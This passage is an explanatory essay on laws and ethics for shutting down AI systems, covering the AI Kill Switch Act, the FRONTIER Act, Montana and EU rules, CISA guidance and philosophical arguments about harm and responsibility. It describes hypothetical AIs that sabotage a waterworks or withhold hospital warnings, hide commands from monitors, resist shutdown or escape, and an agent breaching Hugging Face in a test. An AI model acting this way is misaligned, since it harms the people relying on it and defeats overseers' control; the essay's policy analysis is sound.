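The most direct attempt to regulate such shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would give powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency.

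The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It doesn't cover a waterworks that only uses a large model, or the maker of a small learned controller inside a pump. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

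Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules that require the companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider a graduated set of measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. The mildest slow the model down, limit access to it or reduce its computing power. Others disable a single capability, suspend the model or shut it down. The list also includes moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version, which would matter most to a waterworks.

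However, the bill requires the Secretary only to consider these measures, so the Secretary could write rules that never mention a backup. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reduced computing power and the disabling of individual capabilities among the things companies would have to be able to do, but the bill's text guarantees only the four abilities above. The bill also doesn't require anyone to check that the backup works, and a developer can hardly do that for a plant it has never seen.

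The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but again only when writing the rules. A separate clause requires emergency orders to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. If an AI has done something terrible in one city, an order to stop every copy might well pass that test and still cut off a hospital elsewhere that has no fallback. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Secretary to weigh the harm the order itself would do.

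### When could the government give an order?

Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The table applies the definition of "covered incident" to the waterworks, assuming its AI runs on a model large enough for the bill to cover.

| What happens | Is it a covered incident? |
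|---|---|
| A faulty probe makes the AI double the dose, and nobody is hurt | No |
| The same fault kills ten people | Yes: unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage counts, whatever the motive |
| The AI pursues a goal of its own and overdoses the tank against a clear instruction, but nobody is hurt | Yes, as a "loss-of-control scenario" |
| The AI hides its commands from the monitor | Yes, as concealment |
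| The AI interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | Yes |
| Staff suspect sabotage but can't rule out the probe | Not unless the Secretary concludes that one of the above has happened |
| The AI sabotages a simulated plant in a structured test | No, because the bill excludes tests |

If nobody has died yet, the government's power may therefore depend on the diagnosis that takes longest to make. The break-even calculation can favour stopping an AI at a suspicion of 7%, but that is a weak basis for determining that an incident has occurred. In the meantime, the waterworks would have to act on its own authority, which the bill does not prevent.

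In other respects the definition is very broad. An AI that conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitor meets it even if it does no harm. Models in AISI's tests often left rule-breaking out of their written reasoning. If that counts as concealment, the Secretary could find grounds to act against most leading models, and the bill would rely on the Secretary's restraint.

It is also doubtful that the bill, which excludes tests, would cover the incident most closely associated with it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

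### What happens after an order

The company has to carry out the order as soon as practicable. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu, but could check compliance afterwards through audits and inspections. The company must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records. These would help an investigation at the waterworks, whose own logs don't show what happened inside the model.

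The company must also notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and its possible effects on them. But this duty begins only once the order is issued, so the waterworks might learn of the shutdown only when its AI stops responding. The list of possible actions is open-ended, so the Secretary could order a staged shutdown that gives essential services time to switch, but doesn't have to.

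A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request doesn't suspend the order, because a dangerous AI would otherwise keep running during the argument. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the process may take a week, which would tire the staff running the pumps by hand. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days.

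The waterworks has no right to appeal under the bill, although it may suffer most from a mistaken order. It depends on the developer to appeal and to mention the water supply. A developer that has already moved its other customers to an older model may have little reason to hurry.

Under the bill, companies that break the rules would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The bill exempts non-public information in these reports from public-records laws, which protects trade secrets and security details but would also prevent a waterworks from using a records request to find out what its model had done elsewhere. The waterworks would have to rely on Homeland Security for a warning, and the bill gives the department no general duty to provide one.

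On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. It may have a better chance there, because Lieu's party will control both chambers and House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

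A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination, according to Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent risk as one that is present or impending, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for an incident. The Secretary could also act against a model that its developer had never released.

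The earlier trigger would let the government act before anyone is hurt, but it would also make the government more likely to withdraw an honest AI that an operator is using. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists both bills among those that the next Congress may take up. If both passed as written, two departments could give different orders about the same model. The FRONTIER Act may change first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is rewriting it and may go ahead without him.

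### Laws that bind the operator

Both of these bills put the main duties on developers, but only the operator can build and rehearse a fallback. Montana came close to requiring one. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required any organisation that used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Before a full shutdown, the organisation would have had to consider the disruption that might follow. It would also have needed a fallback and a plan for continuing to run the facility without the AI, and would have had to review them every year and test them.

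That is close to what this kind of emergency requires, though "human control" is too narrow for tasks that run faster than people can follow. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. The enacted section, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires the operator only to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI, and to consider a recognised standard in that policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

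An operator can therefore comply without a tested fallback, and may have no policy on the first day. Even this duty applies only where the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term further but exempts many routine tasks. Setting a town's chlorine dose is surely consequential in the ordinary sense, but a lawyer could still dispute whether an hourly adjustment of 0.1 milligrams is a "consequential decision" under the law.

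The change fits the act's main purpose of limiting government restrictions on computer use. But the introduced version had treated the ability to return critical infrastructure to human control as a public interest strong enough to justify such restrictions, so its sponsor evidently thought the two aims were compatible.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than Montana's law. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, has no such requirement, so TechRadar's article is only partly right to present EU law as an approach without a red button.

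After a stop button halts the AI, the grid still has to run. Article 15 partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Article 26 requires the organisation operating the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A waterworks must therefore at least decide whether its night operator may stop the AI.

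Article 26 also requires an operator to suspend the AI and inform its supplier and the authorities if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk. Taken literally, this could force a hospital to switch off an AI that it has no safe way to replace. The definition of risk covers only danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so a hospital's lawyers might argue that keeping the AI running under tight confinement is acceptable if stopping it would kill patients. But the article contains no explicit exception for operational dependence, and nobody should have to work out that argument during an emergency.

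An EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

In 2024, before Congress considered the question, California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Montana's bill later used similar wording for the second requirement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting. His objection applies equally to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would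 cover a large model that writes advertisements but not a small one that runs a dam.

Newsom has since moved towards the idea. On 18 September 2026, he ordered an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch as one option, according to The Indian Express (2026).

The British government, by contrast, rejected a shutdown power that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home wouldn't stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch against a worldwide threat, but it is weaker when the danger comes from an AI that controls pumps in Leeds, since cutting off its access in Britain would stop it from controlling them.

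The best argument for letting a government order shutdowns is that no single operator sees enough. An operator can easily dismiss one night of odd behaviour at one waterworks, but a regulator that hears of similar nights at twenty could recognise a common cause and stagger the shutdowns. A developer might spot the same pattern, but it loses sales by stopping its model and may wait for better proof. A legal order would also give the developer some protection against angry customers.

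Critics doubt the power would work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Indian Express adds that AI systems run in data centres around the world, with backups designed to keep them going. These obstacles are serious if an AI has escaped onto other people's computers, but matter less if it still runs under its developer's control. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer on the day it received a government order.

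That order relied on export controls, so the American government can already force a model off the market in some circumstances. A law written for AI shutdowns could at least add conditions that a general trade power lacks, such as notice to hospitals.

Misuse is harder to rule out. Thierer thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. A government in dispute with a developer could threaten to declare an incident, and the bill's broad definition of concealment would make that easier. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows courts to review the order. Because both happen after the service has stopped, they would be better at deterring repeated abuse than at preventing it initially.

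A shutdown switch also gives attackers a new target. The Indian Express raises the possibility that hackers could take control of it. If twenty water companies depend on the same model, an attacker with a forged order could disrupt all twenty without access to their equipment. The developer therefore has to verify orders through a separate channel, which takes a few minutes, and the water companies need fallbacks that work even when the order is fake.

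Thierer also worries that companies would meet the official standard and stop there, leaving a "false baseline of safety". A developer could pass all its kill-switch inspections while many of its customers have no way to operate without the model. The same criticism applies to Montana's law, because a written policy can satisfy it.

Reason also reports concern that the AI Kill Switch Act was a hasty response to a single incident. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the main provisions already existed by then.

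The TechRadar article argues for narrower measures: organisations should be able to revoke one agent's passwords and access to one database without stopping the rest of the business, and should keep a map of the models they depend on. Both are useful, and the bill's power to suspend a single account is similarly narrow. But when the suspected AI controls the chlorine pump, revoking its access to the pump has the same effect on the water as a full shutdown, so both measures need the same fallback.

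The case for requiring developers to be able to stop their models is stronger than the case for letting a minister order a shutdown. Being able to stop a model is useful whoever makes the decision, including the developer. Giving a minister that power is reasonable only if the minister must first find out what depends on the model, and no bill described here clearly requires that.

### What the security agencies ask of operators

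Operators can prepare for a shutdown without waiting for legislation. In December 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies ask operators to ensure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for reverting, such as when the AI's output falls below a safety or performance limit. At the waterworks, the rule might be to switch to the backup controller if the AI's dose differs from a hand-tested value by more than 20% twice in a row. A rule like this lets the night operator act without first having to allege sabotage.

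The agencies also want operators to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety procedures and incident plans. Operators should keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, such as an alarm that shares the AI's account. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell whose command opened a valve.

Several requests concern the supplier. Operators should find out where the model runs and whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection. They should also ask the supplier to tell them if it finds any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A contract clause requiring this would give the waterworks the warning that the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't guarantee. The clause also needs a deadline, because without one a supplier that reports a problem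 after three weeks may still have complied.

The guidance is less specific about authority and leaves each operator to decide who may stop the AI. The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and they want clear roles for senior leaders, engineers, security teams and suppliers to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial plants.

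They also warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government even when that harms the customer. A waterworks in Leeds that runs on an American model could lose it through a US government order, although Britain has declined to create a shutdown power of its own. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but American law usually defines that as infrastructure vital to the United States, so the waterworks would have to rely on its own fallback.

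## What do operators owe the people who bear the risk?

An understaffed hospital uses an AI to monitor patients and call for help when one gets worse. The AI is now suspected of withholding warnings. The managers expect about two deaths over the next month if they leave it running, and about two if they switch it off, because tired nurses will miss things. The expected harm is equal, but many people would still feel that the choices differ, and they might disagree about which is worse.

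### Do deaths from sabotage count for more?

Consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, see no moral difference in itself between doing harm and allowing it. To them, a patient's death is equally bad whether an AI withheld a warning or a tired nurse overlooked the patient. Most of their opponents think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. *The New Trolley Problem* (Woollard, 2023) illustrates this with Bob, who has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches a hospital soon. He may not push a boulder out of his way if it will roll downhill and crush Victor. But if the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, Bob may drive on instead of blocking it with his car. In both cases, Bob can survive only if Victor dies.

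The distinction between doing and allowing harm may not favour leaving the AI on. Only switching it off is an action, but people can also do harm without acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

Switching off the AI takes away a protection, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as doing harm or allowing it. If a firefighter sets up a net for someone jumping from a burning building and an enemy pulls it away, the enemy seems to kill the jumper. Jeff McMahan's test is that people who withdraw a protection merely allow harm if they provided it themselves and it either needs their continuing effort or hasn't yet begun to work. A hospital that stops its own AI passes this test. A government that orders the shutdown may not, unless it is acting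 on the hospital's behalf. Other philosophers give more weight to who has a right to the protection, and patients admitted on a promise of monitoring have a good claim to it.

Leaving the AI in control is arguably also an act. Warren Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he is on his way to save five people. Quinn thinks the passenger does harm, because he controls the train and wants it to keep going. The hospital's managers can likewise stop the AI, and they keep it running because they want its work. If Quinn is right, they can't claim to have merely allowed any deaths it causes.

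The comparison isn't perfect, because the managers want the AI's warnings and would be glad if someone blocked its sabotage. Woollard also doubts Quinn's test. A man who lets a log roll into his enemy allows the harm rather than doing it, even if he could stop the log and wants it to hit. A frightened driver who fails to swerve does harm, even without intending it, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver. Nobody has settled whether anyone has that relationship to a driverless car, and Woollard thinks people may have to agree on a convention. But she thinks the rule against doing harm still applies when a machine is driving, so a driverless car shouldn't run over a pedestrian to get its passenger to hospital in time.

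The operator's part in creating the danger also strengthens its reason to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. An operator that installed an AI in good faith is far less guilty than a poisoner. It still has more reason than a bystander to prevent the AI's harm, but that doesn't entitle it to sacrifice the patients who depend on the AI.

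In the grid company's example, this disagreement could change the decision. Stopping was the better choice if the probability of sabotage exceeded 6%, and the staff put it at 7.4%. Counting deaths from sabotage double lowers the threshold to 3%, which strengthens the case for stopping, while counting deaths under the fallback double raises it to 13% and makes carrying on the better choice. The choice between confinement and stopping is less sensitive to the weights. Even if confinement tripled ordinary accidents, deaths from sabotage would have to count nearly six times as much as other deaths before stopping became the better choice.

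People's intuitions here also depend on wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease threatening 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain outcome. Some critics conclude that intuitions about the distinction between doing and allowing harm are unreliable. Frances Kamm replies that the distinction still matters when everyone stands to lose. For example, it seems wrong to drive over one healthy person to get five others to a snakebite treatment in time. Either way, the managers should describe both choices in the same terms before comparing them.

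It seems reasonable to use the distinction to break ties when suspicion is low, since every hospital takes small risks with imperfect equipment. But when the estimated chance of sabotage is 86%, leaving the AI unconfined despite a safer alternative looks much more like harming the patients.

### Who can consent?

Quinn defends the distinction by arguing that a person's body belongs to them only if their say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others. This is also a good reason to consult the people at risk. Patients with recalled Philips ventilators could decide with their doctors whether to keep using them. A hospital patient could refuse the AI's monitoring, though that choice means little if no nurse is free to take over. Electricity customers can't opt out individually, because the company can't stop the AI for one household and keep it running for the neighbours.

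The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life* raises a similar problem for self-driving cars. It questions whether designers have the authority to decide how a car reacts in such an emergency, since this is effectively an end-of-life decision for the person inside. The same doubt applies to a grid engineer who decides which district loses power.

The grid company can at least settle the rules in public beforehand, including how strong a suspicion must be to justify stopping the AI and which customers lose power first. An elected council or a panel of customers could approve the rules. Such approval is weaker than consent, because a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

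### When should the public be told?

People can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. If the waterworks warns its customers about the chlorine, parents can use bottled water for a baby's milk, and dialysis clinics can postpone treatment, because chlorine that gets through their filters can destroy patients' red blood cells. Customers may also report a strange smell that the AI's readings don't explain. The company's managers are poor judges of whether a warning must be withheld, because keeping quiet protects the company's income and reputation.

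One argument for delaying a public warning is that most AIs that set off a single alarm are honest, so customers would learn to ignore a company that announced every alarm. A warning can also strain the service through sensible precautions, even without mass panic, which is rare in disasters. If 50,000 households each store 100 litres of water, they take five million litres, or about seven hours' normal use, from reservoirs that staff may need during a handover. The AI may also read the announcement and act before staff have cut off its access.

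The company can avoid much of this conflict by warning people about the hazard first and explaining the suspected cause later. If it announces, "We can't be sure of the chlorine level tonight," it is telling the truth, and a dialysis patient learns what she needs to know. The AI might still guess the reason, so staff should confine it before they issue the warning if they have time. They can phone clinics and hospitals before they tell anyone else.

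A hospital has less excuse for delaying disclosure when a patient is about to make a choice. If a surgeon plans to rely on the suspect AI during an operation that could wait a month, the patient needs to know about the suspicion before she agrees to the operation.

Any delay in telling the public the full story needs strict limits, because an operator can always find a reason to wait another day. The delay should serve a specific step, such as moving the pumps to the backup controller, and end after a fixed number of hours even if that step isn't finished. An outside body, such as the public health authority, should know from the start and have the power to end the delay. The operator must not say the water is safe unless it knows that it is. If people are already falling ill, or need the information to avoid serious harm, the operator should tell them immediately. Afterwards it should publish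 when it first suspected the AI and why it waited.

Many security researchers already use deadlines like this, giving a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Ninety days is far too long for drinking water, but a fixed deadline would stop the waterworks from putting off the announcement indefinitely.

### Who bears the burden?

The total number of expected deaths doesn't show whose lives are at risk. In the grid company's example, expected deaths over ten days were 0.83 with the AI unconfined and 0.70 with the fallback. Suppose the grid serves a million people and sabotage would threaten them all equally, while the fallback endangers only 700 people who rely on electric medical equipment at home. Leaving the AI unconfined gives each customer a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million. Switching to the fallback gives each of those 700 people a risk of 1 in 1,000 and everyone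 else none.

The total favours stopping the AI. Some philosophers would compare the burdens on individuals instead, and they might favour keeping it running because nobody else faces nearly as large a risk as those 700 people. The company can make this disagreement less important by reducing the risk. Spare batteries, home visits and a warm building with its own generator would lower the total and help the people who are worst off. The company owes them this help because it is asking them to bear a risk for everyone else's benefit.

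The people who bear the risk probably had little influence on the decision to use the AI. People who depend on a ventilator may find it hard to attend a public meeting, whereas a large factory can pay someone to answer a regulator's consultation. Much of the money the AI saved may also have gone to shareholders. Treating everyone alike wouldn't be enough, because a two-hour power cut in every district would be a nuisance for most people but could kill a ventilator user whose home battery lasts 90 minutes. The company could keep a register of customers who rely on medical equipment, ask them what they would need and include them in its drills.

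### Who is responsible when the AI does harm?

If patients die, their families will want to know who is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible only for what they can control. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. But a machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

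One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias points out that people can't always supervise such machines either, because some have more information than their supervisors and others work too fast, such as the computer controlling a nuclear power station.

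His argument is weaker once an alarm has gone off. The hospital's managers still can't predict which warning the AI will withhold, but they know it may withhold some, and they can confine the AI. They are therefore responsible for how they handle that risk.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. They began with weapons but intend their account to cover other machines. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

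Tracking can fail even when a system performs well. A program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies gave good results, but it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. An AI that gives reliable warnings for a year may likewise be responding to something other than the patients' needs. A misaligned AI fails the tracking condition whenever its own goal overrides the hospital's. Confinement can restore some control, since a monitor that blocks harmful commands responds to the hospital's reasons even if the AI doesn't.

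To meet the tracing condition, the hospital needs to train someone to understand the AI's limits and give that person the authority to confine it. Giving the night nurse a stop button isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a person "in the loop" may lack the information or the ability to respond well, and they warn that relying on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility, whatever their formal duties.

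Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver still can't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an explanation. In Kiener's view, people must answer for harm that they caused and had a duty to guard against, even if they took every care. When an AI does harm, these people could include engineers, testers, regulators and users.

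This doesn't fully refute Matthias, because people can owe an explanation without deserving blame. It also leaves a practical problem, since the developer, the supplier and the hospital could each refer a bereaved family to another. The hospital should answer first, because it chose to keep the AI running and the patients were in its care. Compensation needn't wait until someone establishes blame. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance.

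*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. The second view is easier to accept when every option is terrible and the choice would haunt whoever made it, but it would be a poor reason to let an AI suspected of sabotage decide which hospital loses power.

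### Was the main wrong committed earlier?

An operator that keeps a suspected saboteur in control because people would die without it is pleading necessity. The necessity may be real, but the operator may have created it, for example by letting its engineers retire without training replacements.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot may be "locked-in" by a cockpit system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, but he may be responsible if he could have checked the system beforehand and didn't. By the same reasoning, the managers' main wrong at the waterworks may have been giving up their fallback, years before the overdose.

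The lift in Matthias's example doesn't need a learning machine, because a building can run its lifts on fixed rules if people are willing to wait longer. Many operators could likewise keep a simpler controller or a trained team if they were willing to pay for one. Matthias would object that society can't do without learning machines because simpler ones can't handle such complex tasks, and he may be right about some of them.

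Depending on an AI can be justified. A hospital that couldn't recruit enough nurses may have installed one because patients were dying unnoticed. If the AI prevented ten deaths a year for three years, installing it was probably right even if it later causes two deaths. Going without a fallback might also be defensible if the money went to a stroke unit that saved more lives than the fallback would have. Since any budget cut can look sensible afterwards, the managers would have to show that they compared the two options when they made the decision.

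Others may share the blame with the operator. A pilot relies on engineers and inspectors, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty to make the pilot's checks possible. A supplier that conceals how much its product depends on one model is partly to blame if the operator can't replace that model. So is a government that keeps water prices too low to pay for spare staff.

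Even if the managers acted wrongly earlier, they should now do what is safest for patients. If that means keeping the AI under tight limits, they should keep it, because patients shouldn't die to punish the managers. The managers can still commit new wrongs during the emergency, for instance by ignoring strong evidence or hiding it from patients.

The claim that the main wrong came earlier is therefore most convincing when the operator foresaw that it would depend on the AI, could have afforded a fallback and chose to save the money. Such an operator may be right to keep the AI running and still owe the people at risk compensation, an explanation and a working fallback by a fixed date. Without that deadline, the operator could remain dependent on the AI and use that to justify keeping it running the next time sabotage is suspected.

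### Does the AI have interests of its own?

The philosopher Christian List, whose view Woollard finds highly plausible, argues that AI systems can have rights only in the way that a university can. He thinks they lack conscious experience and so don't matter for their own sake, which means that their rights depend on whether granting them would benefit those who do. If List is right, an AI suspected of sabotage has no interest in staying switched on that could be weighed against a patient's life.

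His conclusion depends on the claim that these systems aren't conscious, which nobody can test directly. An operator who is unsure can pause the AI without destroying it. If the developer keeps the model's weights and the operator keeps the AI's notes and memory, people can restart it later. Investigators need the same records, so keeping them takes little extra effort.

A pause would protect any interest the AI had in continuing to exist, but not an interest in staying active or finishing its work. Still, a pause is reversible, unlike a patient's death. Permanently deleting the model would be harder to justify if its interests count. Deletion would also protect patients little more than a pause does, because a stored copy that isn't running can't withhold a warning.
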